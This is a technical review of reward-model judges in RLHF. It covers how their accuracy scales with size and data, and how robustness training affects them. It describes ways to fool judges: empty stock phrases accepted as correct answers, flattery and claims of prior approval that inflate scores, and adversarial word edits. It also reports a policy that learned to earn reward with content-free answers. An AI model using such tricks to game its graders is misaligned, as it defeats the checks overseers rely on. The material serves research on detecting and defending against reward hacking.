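A judge's accuracy drops as the policy improves. The final judge that Bai and colleagues trained was right on 74% of pairs from their original policy, 70% from best-of-n sampling and 67% from policies trained by reinforcement learning. By their formula, a seven-point gain in accuracy takes about a hundred times as much data. Part of the drop probably isn't due to exploitation, because two good answers are harder to rank than a good one and a bad one.

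Another of their experiments detects exploitation more directly. They split the comparisons in half, trained one judge on each half, and used only one judge to train a policy. With judges of 52 billion parameters, the two sets of scores stayed close for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the judge used in training gave higher scores than the other. The policy had evidently exploited errors specific to one half of the data, and a larger dataset should reduce such errors. The test can't detect errors that both judges share, such as those caused by a bias in the annotators' choices.

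### Data composition and quality

A small dataset can produce a better judge than a much larger one. Shen and colleagues trained judges of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets and tested them on RewardBench, a collection of comparisons in areas such as chat, reasoning and safety. Training on 10,000 comparisons from SafeRLHF gave better results than training on 140,000 from Bai and colleagues' HH-RLHF. Adding data from the same source often failed to improve RewardBench scores and sometimes lowered them, even when it raised accuracy on held-out pairs from that source. The larger models also gained less from each doubling of the data.

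The theory can accommodate some of this. Only the product pM enters the data ceiling, so making comparisons ten times as relevant to the prompts has the same effect as collecting ten times as many. For the same reason, random label errors should do limited damage. If noise made ten comparisons only as useful as one clean comparison, log M would fall by 2.3, and at 300,000 comparisons √log M would fall from 3.55 to 3.21.

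When Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels at random, judges kept between 79% and 95% of their accuracy. Those percentages overstate how well the judges held up, because guessing already scores 50%. A judge that falls from 70% to 65% keeps 93% of its accuracy but loses a quarter of its advantage over guessing. Reversed labels mostly made the judges less confident, which leaves many rankings intact. Systematic errors, such as a preference for padded answers, don't average out the way random reversals do.

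*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found large benefits from selecting and correcting comparisons. It reports minimal gains from adding uncurated pairs but steady gains from adding curated ones. A judge with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 290,000 pairs (1.8% of a collection of 16 million), outperformed the best earlier open judge, which had 70 billion parameters. These results are from benchmark comparisons, so they don't show how long a policy could train against the judge before gold reward fell.

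Curation also needs a standard for deciding which labels are wrong. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that the labels in two popular datasets often disagreed with a separate reward model. Those pairs are worth checking, but the reward model may be wrong instead of the label. If developers delete every such pair, a judge trained on the remaining data could learn the reward model's mistakes.

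### Comparisons gathered from the current policy

The law assumes that all the pairs are chosen in advance. Choosing each pair after seeing earlier results can require far fewer comparisons. With exact labels and a single prompt, an annotator can compare the winner of each comparison with a new answer. M comparisons then find the best of M + 1 answers, whereas comparing every pair finds the best of only about √(2M). With 20,000 comparisons, that is 20,001 answers instead of about 200. The number of comparisons needed to find the best of n answers therefore grows in proportion to n instead of n², but M comparisons can still cover at most 2M answers.

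Experiments also favour fresh comparisons, although real preference learning is more complicated than a knockout tournament. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, updated a judge and a policy together after every 64 comparisons. The policy generated 16 answers to each prompt. The judge had 100 additional output networks, and the algorithm requested a label for the pair of answers on which their predictions differed most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, 9-billion-parameter policies did as well as policies trained in the usual way on 200,000 labels for the starting policy's answers.

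They also project that a million labels gathered this way would match a billion gathered in advance. That projection extends the conventional method's curve 5,000 times beyond its largest dataset, so it deserves little confidence. The tenfold saving was measured, but the choice of comparisons doesn't account for all of it. The new method also used a modified training rule, which the conventional method lacked, to prevent the collapse common in earlier online training. A larger reward model supplied both the labels and the final evaluation, so the result has yet to be confirmed with people.

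Bai and colleagues ran a cleaner test of whether the source of the comparisons matters. They trained one judge on 44,000 comparisons from the original policy, and another on a mixture of the same size, two thirds of which came from best-of-n sampling or from policies already trained by reinforcement learning. They then trained a policy against each judge with identical settings. Human annotators clearly preferred the policy trained against the mixture's judge.

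Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured overoptimization over four rounds. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts, a gold model labelled the pairs of answers, and the researchers trained a new judge and then a new policy. With the first judge, gold reward fell below its starting level at divergences beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round, gold reward stayed above that level, even when the judge had learned only from the newest 1,000 comparisons. That judge had no more data than the first one, so the improvement came partly from which policy's answers were compared.

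Training on the comparisons from all rounds worked better still, but the gains levelled off after the third round and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. The models were small, with 410 million parameters in the policy and at most 160 million in the judge. Starting each round from the original policy was safest. When rounds continued from the previous round's policy instead, a policy that had already overoptimized often failed to recover, even with a judge trained on its latest answers.

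## Larger judges faced with deceptive answers

Training a policy against every judge takes a lot of compute. A lighter test shows all the judges the same misleading answers and counts how often each one misjudges them. Among judges with no special training against deception, larger reward models trained on comparisons are usually harder to fool, but size doesn't reliably predict robustness in language models that only follow a grading prompt, and some of the largest are among the easiest to fool.

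### Reward models trained on comparisons

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters as reward models. They used 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. Both answers in a pair responded to the same question, and the one with more net votes was treated as better. The researchers used each pair once and measured each model's loss on comparisons from other sources during training.

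Three of those test sets contain deceptive answers. In one, the deceptive answer is a good answer with factual errors inserted. The other two pair a good answer with one that reads well but is off-topic, incomplete or subtly wrong. On all three, loss fell as a power law in the number of training pairs, at every model size. Wang and colleagues conclude that the weaknesses policies exploit in reward models may come from too little training data.

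Size mattered more on questions with a checkable answer, such as mathematics and programming. The smallest model improved on none of the six test sets with such questions, the middle one improved slightly on some and got worse on others, and the largest improved on all six.

Subjective preferences showed no such trend. Loss on choices made by chatbot users, trained annotators and GPT-4 soon levelled off or rose as training continued. Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to style. Early in training, the model ranked about 82% of pairs correctly when the better answer was longer, but only 57% when it was shorter. Accuracy then stayed roughly level on the first kind of pair and rose with the logarithm of the data on the second, as it should if a judge relies on length at first and slowly learns to assess content. But many chatbot users and GPT-4 seem to like long, heavily formatted answers,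 so a judge that stops rewarding style will disagree with them more often.

To test this explanation, Wang and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted the annotator's choice in each pair from the difference in the judge's scores and the differences in length and formatting. With this correction, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one on two of the three subjective sets, so style explains why size had seemed not to help. More training data still brought no improvement, which they call an open question.

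The power law is also less impressive in terms of mistakes, because a judge's loss can fall on pairs it already ranks correctly. If its margin on such a pair grows from 1 to 2, its loss on that pair falls from 0.31 to 0.13. Wang and colleagues report accuracy on the three deceptive sets only for models that they fine-tuned further on standard preference data. The table shows the average accuracy across the three sets.

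| Fine-tuning comparisons | 7B | 7B, forum pairs first | 72B | 72B, forum pairs first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 7,000 | 79.5% | 84.3% | 83.0% | 86.4% |
| About 100,000 | 79.8% | 81.3% | 84.0% | 83.5% |
| About 800,000 | 82.4% | 83.6% | 85.9% | 85.5% |

Making the judge ten times larger adds about 4 points of accuracy without the forum pairs and 2 points with them. The forum pairs help most when other comparisons are scarce, and with the two larger datasets they don't help the 72-billion-parameter model. These accuracies include the correction for style, but a policy would train on the uncorrected scores, which may be easier to exploit.

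Published reward models also tend to improve with size, but differences in training obscure the trend. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared eight of them on RewardHackBench, which pairs honest answers with deceptive ones. For questions about law, policy and compliance, two attorneys wrote or revised the honest answers. A language model then rewrote each answer to contain a single flaw, such as an invented authority, a missing step in the argument or a deleted caveat, while keeping the length almost the same. Law students reviewed the results. The remaining pairs come from LLMBar, an older test that also supplied one of the deceptive sets in *WorldPM*.

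The last column below excludes 226 of the 967 pairs, those in which the deceptive answer responds to a different question from the one asked.

| Reward model | Parameters | Prefers the honest answer | Without off-topic pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | 0.6B | 67.5% | 72.2% |
| InternLM2 | 1.8B | 70.0% | 75.4% |
| GRM | 3B | 74.2% | 69.6% |
| Skywork V2 (Llama 3.2) | 3B | 82.8% | 83.3% |
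| RM-Mistral | 7B | 71.0% | 78.3% |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | 8B | 84.1% | 81.6% |
| FsfairX | 8B | 71.8% | 77.3% |
| InternLM2 | 20B | 79.9% | 83.9% |

The largest model trails two much smaller ones on the full test, and Liu and colleagues conclude that scale alone does not solve the problem. Their conclusion is fair, since even the best model prefers the deceptive answer in about one pair in six. But the largest model trails only because of off-topic answers. Without them it ranks first, though its lead over the better 3-billion-parameter model is too small to mean much.

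The two models with 8 billion parameters are 12 points apart on the full test, while the two InternLM2 models are only 10 points apart even though one is eleven times the size of the other. How a developer trains a reward model evidently matters at least as much as its size, and a ranking across developers can't separate the two effects. The InternLM2 pair is the fairest comparison available here. The larger model did better on four of the five kinds of deception. It did worse on answers that rely on false or unsupported authority, scoring 83.8% to the smaller model's 89.9%.

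### Language models prompted to grade

A judge can make much simpler mistakes than these. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave language models a question, its correct answer and a response, and asked whether the response reached the correct answer. The ten responses they tried had no content, so rejecting them takes no knowledge of mathematics. Some were a blank or a punctuation mark, and others were stock phrases that announce a solution without giving one.

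On average over five sets of questions, Qwen2.5 accepted 12.6% of the empty responses at 7 billion parameters and 66.8% at 72 billion. Llama 3 accepted 76.9% at 8 billion and 80.6% at 70 billion. Zhao and colleagues also tested all seven sizes of Qwen2.5 and found that as the model gets larger, false acceptances rise, fall and rise again, while accuracy on ordinary responses rises steadily.

| Parameters of Qwen2.5 | False acceptances | Accuracy on ordinary responses |
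|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Lowest | 55.2% |
| 1.5B and 3B | High | 84.0% and 88.4% |
| 7B and 14B | Low | 89.1% and 92.4% |
| 32B and 72B | High | 93.3% and 94.3% |

The smallest model's low rate of accepting deceptive answers is weak evidence of robustness. Its verdicts agree with GPT-4o's barely more often than chance, and a judge that rejects nearly everything will also reject empty responses. The higher rate among the largest models is more worrying, because they are the most accurate on ordinary responses and developers would naturally choose them.

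Zhao and colleagues suspect that the largest models solve the problem themselves, compare their own solution with the correct answer, and mostly ignore the response. They tested this by removing the question from the prompt, which left the models nothing to solve. The 72-billion-parameter model's false acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on high-school mathematics. On open-ended questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

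The explanation is plausible for Qwen2.5 in mathematics. The 72-billion-parameter model also accepted fewer empty responses on Olympiad problems (54.0%) than on arithmetic, which makes sense if it has to solve a problem before it can make this mistake. The larger Llama model fits the explanation less well, since it accepted slightly more on Olympiad problems (89.1%) than on arithmetic (83.4%). If the explanation is right, these judges fail because they are doing a different task from the one in the prompt, not because they lack ability. A developer may be able to correct that without a larger model, by changing the prompt or retraining the judge on labelled examples of empty answers.

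Responses can also try to persuade the judge. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write mathematical solutions with deliberate errors, then inserted one of seven kinds of persuasion, such as flattery, a claim of expert approval, or a reminder that the judge had approved similar work before. Fourteen judges scored the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without the persuasion. Each judge had 42 average scores, one for each combination of six problem sets and seven kinds of persuasion.

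Persuasion raised 25 of these scores for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, but only 18 for the version with 8 billion. It also raised more scores for GPT-4o (14) than for the smaller GPT-4o mini (11). The Qwen2.5 results show no clear trend. The last column gives the average rise for the most effective appeal, the reminder of earlier approval.

| Parameters of Qwen2.5 | Scores raised, of 42 | Average rise from the strongest appeal |
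|---|---|---|
| 1B | 32 | 3.7% |
| 3B | 25 | 8.5% |
| 7B | 37 | 7.9% |
| 14B | 40 | 2.4% |
| 72B | 30 | 4.0% |

The 14-billion-parameter model was the easiest to influence by one measure and the hardest by the other. Hwang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be more open to persuasion because they understand it better. The data hardly support that as a general rule, but they do show that resistance to persuasion does not improve steadily with size.

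The effects of persuasion are also small compared with the scores. Even without persuasion, the 72-billion-parameter model gave the flawed solutions about 3.4 points out of 5, and the strongest appeal added only about 0.13. Some of those 3.4 points may be legitimate, because the grading prompt also asked for credit for clarity and completeness. But a policy could gain far more from a judge that overlooks errors than from any of these persuasive sentences.

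### Longer reasoning before the verdict

A developer can also use more computation for each verdict by having the judge write out its reasoning first. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared three small Qwen3 models with their built-in reasoning mode on and off. The following accuracies are for the hard chat section of RewardBench, which comes mainly from LLMBar's deceptive pairs. Each model judged every pair in both orders.

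| Parameters of Qwen3 | Immediate verdict | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 44.5% | 46.6% |
| 1.7B | 46.6% | 60.1% |
| 4B | 60.1% | 78.8% |

Reasoning barely helps the smallest model, which stays below the 50% expected from guessing. It raises accuracy by 14 points for the middle model and 19 for the largest. With reasoning, the 1.7-billion-parameter model is as accurate as the 4-billion-parameter model without it. On these pairs, reasoning took a modest 1.6 to 1.9 times as much computation as an immediate verdict.

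Jayarao and colleagues also checked whether irrelevant changes altered the 4-billion-parameter model's verdict. They swapped the order of the answers, padded the worse one, or added remarks about who wrote an answer or how many people preferred it. The verdict stayed the same about 91% of the time with reasoning and 85% without it. It was least consistent under padding, at 83% with reasoning and 74% without. These figures measure only consistency, so a judge that prefers the wrong answer both times still counts as robust.

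Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step gives less dependable results. Zhao and colleagues did this with four of their judges, sampling five verdicts per response and taking the majority. The table shows average false acceptances over the same five question sets.

| Judge | Immediate verdict | Step by step, majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 12.6% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 66.8% | 50.9% |
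| Llama 3, 8B | 76.9% | 41.5% |
| Llama 3, 70B | 80.6% | 69.4% |

Three of the four judges improved, so Zhao and colleagues somewhat overstate it when they say such strategies fail to make judges more robust. But the exception was the best judge of the four, and its rate more than tripled overall, rising from 12.8% to 87.6% on grade-school arithmetic. The 72-billion Qwen model also got worse on arithmetic, while its rate on a set of general-knowledge questions fell from 51.4% to 5.3%. This pattern looks a lot like the suspected habit of solving the problem first. A prompt that asks for step-by-step thought may encourage that habit, and arithmetic offers the most opportunity for it. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the experiment changed the prompt and the number of verdicts at the same time.

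Step-by-step prompting also tended to make persuasion more effective in Hwang and colleagues' experiment, though they tested it with only one judge on one set of problems. The judge often used the persuasive sentence to justify its score.

The difference from Jayarao and colleagues' results may come from training. Qwen3 was trained with a reasoning mode, while the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 judges were ordinary chat models given a different instruction. OpenAI's o1, which was trained to reason, accepted 6.0% of Zhao and colleagues' empty responses, while GPT-4o accepted 14.6%, but this is only a hint because the two models differ in other ways. Greater accuracy on fixed pairs doesn't show that a judge is robust either, since Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges were more accurate than their other judges but usually trained worse policies.

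### Why size helps in some tests and not in others

Whether size helps a judge probably depends on what it needs to notice the deception. Larger models have more knowledge and read more carefully, both of which are needed to find a false statement in a fluent answer. In *WorldPM*, the InternLM2 pair and the Qwen3 models, larger judges do better on answers of this kind. Rejecting a blank response takes only attention to the instructions, so a larger model has no advantage there, and its ability to solve the problem may even distract it.

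Training may matter just as much, but the studies confound it with the kind of deception. The judges in *WorldPM* and on RewardHackBench were trained on large numbers of comparisons. Most of the judges that accepted empty answers or gave in to persuasion were general-purpose models not trained to grade. Separating these explanations would require testing both types of judge, from one model family, on both types of deception.

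The measures also reward different things. A judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts can do well by being strict, as the smallest Qwen2.5 model shows, so its rate of false acceptances means little without its accuracy on correct responses. Strictness doesn't help when a judge has to choose between two answers. A change in score is even harder to interpret, because a judge that already gives a wrong solution 4.5 out of 5 can't be persuaded to raise the score much, and would look more robust than one that starts at 3.

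### Fixed answers and a policy that searches

All of these rates are averages over answers that the policy did not choose, but a policy in training needs only one kind of answer that works. GPT-4o accepted 14.6% of the empty responses on average, but it accepted the most successful one 53.6% of the time on grade-school arithmetic. When the reward is simply yes or no, an empty response earns more reward than the policy's honest attempts if the judge accepts it more often. A policy that solves 40% of the arithmetic problems would therefore earn more by submitting that empty response instead, although the average rate suggests that it would earn less.

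The lists of deceptive answers are also incomplete, and a policy in training can try thousands of variations on them. Zhao and colleagues searched a collection of 1.5 million short texts for phrases similar in meaning to the ones they already had. They tried six of the new phrases on GPT-4o, which accepted the most successful one on half of the arithmetic problems. Hwang and colleagues combined two kinds of persuasion in one solution. With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge, the most effective combination raised scores by about 8% on average, more than three times the effect of the strongest single appeal.

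Wang and colleagues did include a mild search, in which their forum-trained judges picked the best of 256 answers per prompt from a 7-billion-parameter policy, a divergence of about 4.5 nats. On one benchmark, the 72-billion-parameter judge picked clearly better answers than the 7-billion-parameter judge, and its choices kept improving until it had trained on about 10 million forum pairs. On the other benchmark, its choices were best after only 600,000 pairs. Other language models scored both benchmarks, and without a correction for length, the second mostly rewarded longer answers.

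Zhao and colleagues began their study because a policy had learned to exploit the weakness on its own. They were training a 7-billion-parameter policy on 30,000 questions, with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, ten times its size, as the judge. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words), while its divergence from the starting policy rose sharply. On 5,000 new questions, about 94% of the trained policy's answers consisted only of the same opening phrase, yet the judge marked about 90% of the answers correct.

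## What robustness training costs a judge in accuracy

Robustness training has so far reduced judges' accuracy on ordinary comparisons only slightly, though most of the attacks tested were narrow. Four studies each compare a judge that had this training with a similar judge that didn't. Bukharin and colleagues trained a judge on answers from a policy that had learned to attack it. Tamber and colleagues used damaged copies of the training answers, and Zhao and colleagues used empty answers of the kind their policy had learned to submit. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, trained a judge to give an answer and its paraphrase the same score, and theirs is the only judge that clearly lost accuracy.

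| Judge size | Added in training | Clean accuracy | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | About 1,000 pairs with an attacking policy's answers | 83.3% → 84.0% | The attack stops working after two rounds |
| 8B | A paraphrase of every answer, with a penalty for unequal scores | 83.9% → 80.2% | Accuracy on altered pairs: 68.4% → 70.6% |
| 3B | Damaged copies of answers | 63.3% → 62.9% | Successful attacks with random edits: 93.3% → 62.7% |
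| 8B | Damaged copies of answers | 66.9% → 67.8% | Not measured |
| 7B | 20,000 empty answers | 95.0% → 94.5%, and 82.5% → 84.4% on a harder test | Empty answers accepted: 1.1% → 0.1% |

Each study used its own benchmarks and attacks, so only the changes within a row are meaningful. The paraphrase row is an unweighted average of four categories of comparison.

### Answers from an attacking policy

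Bukharin and colleagues' method, Adv-RM, trains a policy to find answers that the judge overrates. The difficulty is recognizing such an answer without asking a person. Adv-RM uses a second judge for this, on the assumption that an answer is probably bad if the target judge scores it well and the second judge scores it very low. For an answer y to a prompt x, the attacking policy's reward is

$$R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y)\qquad\text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x)$$

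where R₁ is the target judge's score, R₂ is the second judge's score, and T is the average score that the target gives to the starting policy's answers. Below that threshold the reward is much lower, but it still rises with R₁, which pushes the policy back towards answers the target likes.

The weight λ was between 8 and 12, with both judges' scores scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. At λ = 10, an answer that scores 1 with the target and −2 with the second judge gets a reward of 21, while an answer that scores 3 and 0 gets only 3. The policy therefore searches mainly for answers that the second judge scores very low and the target scores slightly above average.

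Adv-RM keeps only the attacking policy's answers on which the two judges disagree unusually strongly. It pairs each with a good ordinary answer to the same prompt and labels the attacking policy's answer as worse. It then trains a new judge from scratch on the original comparisons plus about 1,000 of these pairs, and repeats the attack on the new judge. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded.

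No person checks the added labels, so the method depends on disagreement indicating low quality. Disagreement had a −0.70 correlation with gold reward among the attacking policy's answers, but only −0.05 among ordinary answers, so it is informative only when it is extreme. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method also can't find an answer that both judges overrate.

The attack also works on far larger judges. When the attacking policy had 8 billion parameters, human annotators confirmed success rates of 100% against a published judge with 27 billion parameters, 83% against one with 70 billion and 79% against one with 340 billion. The first judge gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, the second to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. Bukharin and colleagues retrained only judges with 8 billion parameters, so their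 work doesn't show how much accuracy the larger ones would lose if they were made robust.

The retrained judge's gain of 0.7 points on RewardBench is too small to count as an improvement, because the benchmark has only about 3,000 pairs and each score has a standard error of roughly 0.7 points. Accuracy rose by 2.9 points on hard chat questions and fell by 1.1 on ordinary chat. Bukharin and colleagues also used RewardBench to choose which checkpoint of each judge to keep, so it isn't an independent test. The result is good evidence that retraining didn't reduce accuracy by much, but weak evidence that it increased accuracy.

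Only this study measured gold reward while a policy trained on the robust judge. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the judges and policies had 8 billion. With an ordinary judge, gold reward peaked after about 50 steps and then fell. With the Adv-RM judge, it declined little, but its peak was only slightly higher. Robustness training therefore mostly protected against optimizing the policy for too long. In a second experiment, which used human preference data, other language models rated the policies. Training with the Adv-RM judge kept improving on the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as training with an ordinary judge.

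Judges trained on many more than 1,000 attack pairs produced worse policies, though this harm did not appear on RewardBench. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attacking policy's answers are too alike and that the judge overfits to them. The whole procedure takes about three times as much computation as ordinary training of a judge and a policy.

### Equal scores for paraphrases

Wu and colleagues altered the pairs in RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. For example, they paraphrased the answers, added typos, put the text in quotation marks, or added a harmless comment to code. Leading judges of all sizes lost accuracy. Swapping the formats of the correct and incorrect answers to math problems reduced one judge's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

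To make a judge less sensitive to such changes, they used a language model to paraphrase every answer in the training set. Their training data contain human scores for single answers instead of comparisons, so the judge learns to predict the score s by minimizing

$$\big(R(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\big(R(x,y)-R(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

where ỹ is the paraphrase of y. The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second penalizes any difference between the scores of an answer and its paraphrase, and the main experiments gave it a weight α of 10. A judge that gave every answer the same score would make the second term zero, so a heavy penalty could plausibly blur some real differences in quality.

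| Category | Original pairs | Altered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% |

Accuracy on the original pairs fell in every category, by 1.7 to 5.7 points. Accuracy on altered pairs rose in three of the four categories, even though most of the alterations did not resemble paraphrases. In the fourth, safety, accuracy fell on both kinds of pairs. It fell more on the original pairs, so the gap narrowed from 9.2 points to 5.8, which a developer who looked only at the gap would mistake for an improvement.

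Wu and colleagues argue that accuracy on the original pairs overstates a judge's ability. In every mathematical pair in RewardBench, the correct answer is in a box and the incorrect one follows a heading, so a judge can score well by looking at the format. If robustness training removes that habit, the lower accuracy isn't a loss of ability. This may well explain part of the drop in accuracy on reasoning, but it can't explain the drop on safety, where the judge also got worse on altered pairs. Wu and colleagues suggest the cause there is a lack of dedicated safety examples in the training data.

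Most of the lost accuracy appears even without the penalty. Wu and colleagues also trained a judge on the paraphrases as ordinary extra examples, giving each the original answer's human score. Averaged over the four categories, that judge's accuracy fell 2.5 points on original pairs and rose 0.4 on altered ones. Replacing the extra examples with the penalty lowered accuracy on original pairs by another 1.2 points and raised it on altered ones by another 1.9. One possible reason for the losses is that a paraphrase can be slightly better or worse than the original, so its inherited score is partly wrong.

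The judges then selected the best of 64 answers, a divergence of about 3.2 nats from the original policy. In a second test, a policy was fine-tuned on the selected answers. Although the robust judge had lower clean accuracy, a language model with 70 billion parameters preferred its results to the ordinary judge's in up to 59% of cases. The optimization was mild, and there was no gold reward to check the results against.

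### Damaged copies of ordinary answers

Tamber and colleagues treat reward models as one of several kinds of model that score text. Search engines use two others. Retrievers find documents relevant to a query, and rerankers rank them. All three fail when they score a worse text above a better one, so the same attacks and defences apply to each.

Their basic method makes a damaged copy ỹ of each training answer and adds a penalty to the loss if the copy outscores the original:

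$$w\,\max\big(0,\;R(x,\tilde y)-R(x,y)\big)^2$$

The weight w sets the strength of the training. One version of the training makes random edits, such as typing errors and repeated words. Another uses the judge's gradients to find a replacement word, or part of a word, that would raise the score. A third inserts an unrelated sentence. A fourth adapts Mądry and colleagues' method to text by making small changes to the numerical vectors that represent each word, much as an image attacker changes pixels. The combined version uses all four.

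They tested each 3-billion-parameter judge on 300 rejected answers that all the judges had originally ranked below the better answer. An attack could make up to 512 successive edits to a rejected answer, and it succeeded if the edited answer outscored the better one. The last column below is for an attack that none of the judges trained against, which replaces words with others that a language model predicts are likely in context.

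| Training | Clean accuracy | Random edits succeed | Gradient-guided edits succeed | Plausible replacements succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.3% | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% |
| Random edits, strong | 63.6% | 29.7% | 70.0% | 95.0% |
| Gradient-guided edits, strong | 62.8% | 30.3% | 42.0% | 89.7% |
| Word vectors, strong | 62.8% | 85.7% | 91.3% | 97.3% |
| Inserted sentences, strong | 64.3% | 84.7% | 93.0% | 98.0% |
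| Combined, medium | 62.9% | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% |

Clean accuracy, averaged over two benchmarks, hardly changes. The best defences cut the success rate of random edits by more than 60 percentage points, but plausible replacements still fool every judge about 90% of the time or more. That attack does need more edits against the combined judge, 83 on average compared with 49 against the ordinary one. Training on altered word vectors, the method closest to adversarial training in vision, gives little protection against any of the three attacks.

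Tamber and colleagues conclude that developers needn't give up effectiveness for robustness, and that the training often improves both. Their choice of settings partly guarantees this. For each method, they set the medium strength to the value with the lowest loss on ordinary held-out comparisons, and chose weak and strong settings that kept the loss below the ordinary judge's. This is sensible for building a useful judge, but it excludes any setting at which robustness would have raised the loss above the ordinary judge's. By contrast, image benchmarks fix the attacker's limit in advance, so developers have to accept whatever accuracy remains on unattacked images.

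In another experiment, Gemini 3 Flash, a language model from Google, compared policies with 8 billion parameters that had been trained against judges of the same size. When training used the weaker of two divergence penalties, it preferred the policy from the medium-strength robust judge in 46.3% of cases and the policy from the ordinary judge in 42.6%. With the stronger penalty, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. The robust judge's policies also stayed closer to their starting point.

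These differences are statistically significant but small, and there was again no gold reward. It is also unclear whether the runs went far enough to test robustness properly. The policy trained on the ordinary judge still beat its starting point by 55.5% to 39.2%, so any exploitation had not undone the benefits of training.

A very large set of ordinary comparisons may protect a judge about as well as this training does. Tamber and colleagues attacked three published judges built on 26 million comparisons, with no adversarial training that they knew of:

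| Judge size | Random edits succeed | Gradient-guided edits succeed | Plausible replacements succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 86.0% | 86.3% | 95.0% |
| 3B | 57.3% | 68.3% | 89.7% |
| 8B | 84.0% | 88.0% | 93.7% |

The 3-billion-parameter judge in this family has the same base model as Tamber and colleagues' judge and is about as robust as their combined version. But the advantage disappears at 8 billion parameters, so neither the amount of data nor the size of the judge explains the results well.

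### Empty answers labelled as wrong

Zhao and colleagues retrained a judge to reject answers without content. They had a language model solve 20,000 questions from an existing training set and kept only the first sentence of each solution, which typically states a plan, such as finding the median and the average. They labelled these sentences incorrect and added them to 160,000 ordinary verdicts. None of the added sentences matched any of the ten phrases and punctuation marks in their test.

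Another team had already trained the same 7-billion-parameter base model on the 160,000 verdicts alone, so its judge is a close comparison. That judge accepted 1.1% of empty answers on average, and the retrained one accepted 0.1%. The highest rate for any phrase on any question set fell from 11.5% to 2.9%.

Most of the protection came from ordinary training. The base model accepted 12.6% of the empty answers before either team trained it. Training on the 160,000 verdicts lowered that rate by 11.5 points, and training on the 20,000 additional examples lowered it by one more. The verdicts came from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which itself accepts two thirds of empty answers. The smaller judge evidently learned to match that model's verdicts on real answers without learning its tendency to accept empty ones.

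Clean accuracy fell by about half a point on one benchmark and rose by 1.9 points on a harder one, while agreement with human verdicts was almost unchanged. Zhao and colleagues did not train a policy on the retrained judge, although they had discovered the problem through a policy. A new policy might have found some other kind of answer that the retrained judge wrongly accepts.

### Robustness training at different sizes

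How adversarial training scales is better documented for language models that classify text than for reward judges. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe et al., 2025) compared Pythia and Qwen2.5 models on several classification tasks, such as spam detection, under several attacks. Larger models weren't consistently more robust without adversarial training. When trained adversarially, they needed fewer adversarial examples but more computation to reach a given level of robustness.

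Both results can be true because a larger model takes more computation to process each example. If a model ten times larger needs half as many examples, its training still takes about five times as much computation. The larger model therefore suits a developer who is short of attack examples, while the smaller one suits a developer who is short of computation. Neither result measures the loss in clean accuracy.

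The closest evidence for judges is Tamber and colleagues' comparison of two model sizes. At medium strength, the combined training lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 points at 3 billion parameters and raised it by 0.9 at 8 billion. At high strength, the changes were −0.4 and +0.2. These results are consistent with an accuracy loss that shrinks with size, but they could also reflect random variation between training runs. Tamber and colleagues attacked the retrained judge only at the smaller size. They trained the larger judge at strengths tuned for the smaller one, and it may have kept its accuracy because it became less robust.

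Zhao and colleagues retrained a second judge with 32 billion parameters. It was more accurate than the 7-billion-parameter version on both benchmarks, but it accepted 0.8% of empty answers, compared with 0.1% for the smaller judge. They had no judge of that size trained only on the ordinary verdicts, so the effect of robustness training on its accuracy is unknown.

None of these experiments measures both clean accuracy and robustness, with and without robustness training, at more than one judge size. They therefore can't show whether the accuracy lost to this training shrinks with scale for judges, as it does for image classifiers.

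### How far "free" robustness goes

Robustness training should reduce accuracy very little when the attack exploits something that ordinary comparisons almost never contain, such as gibberish in the middle of an answer or an answer that is only a colon. A judge can learn to reject such answers without changing how it ranks normal ones. The additional examples may even make a judge more accurate if it has overfitted a small dataset, as adversarial training sometimes did for image classifiers with few training images.

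Robustness training is more likely to reduce a judge's accuracy when the policy exploits a cue that helps the judge on ordinary pairs, such as length, a confident tone or tidy formatting. Wu and colleagues' paraphrases are probably the closest test of this, because rewording an answer can change its style while preserving most of its meaning. Theirs is also the only judge that clearly lost accuracy. Their experiment doesn't isolate the cause, but it suggests that the other studies found almost no loss because of the attacks the researchers chose.

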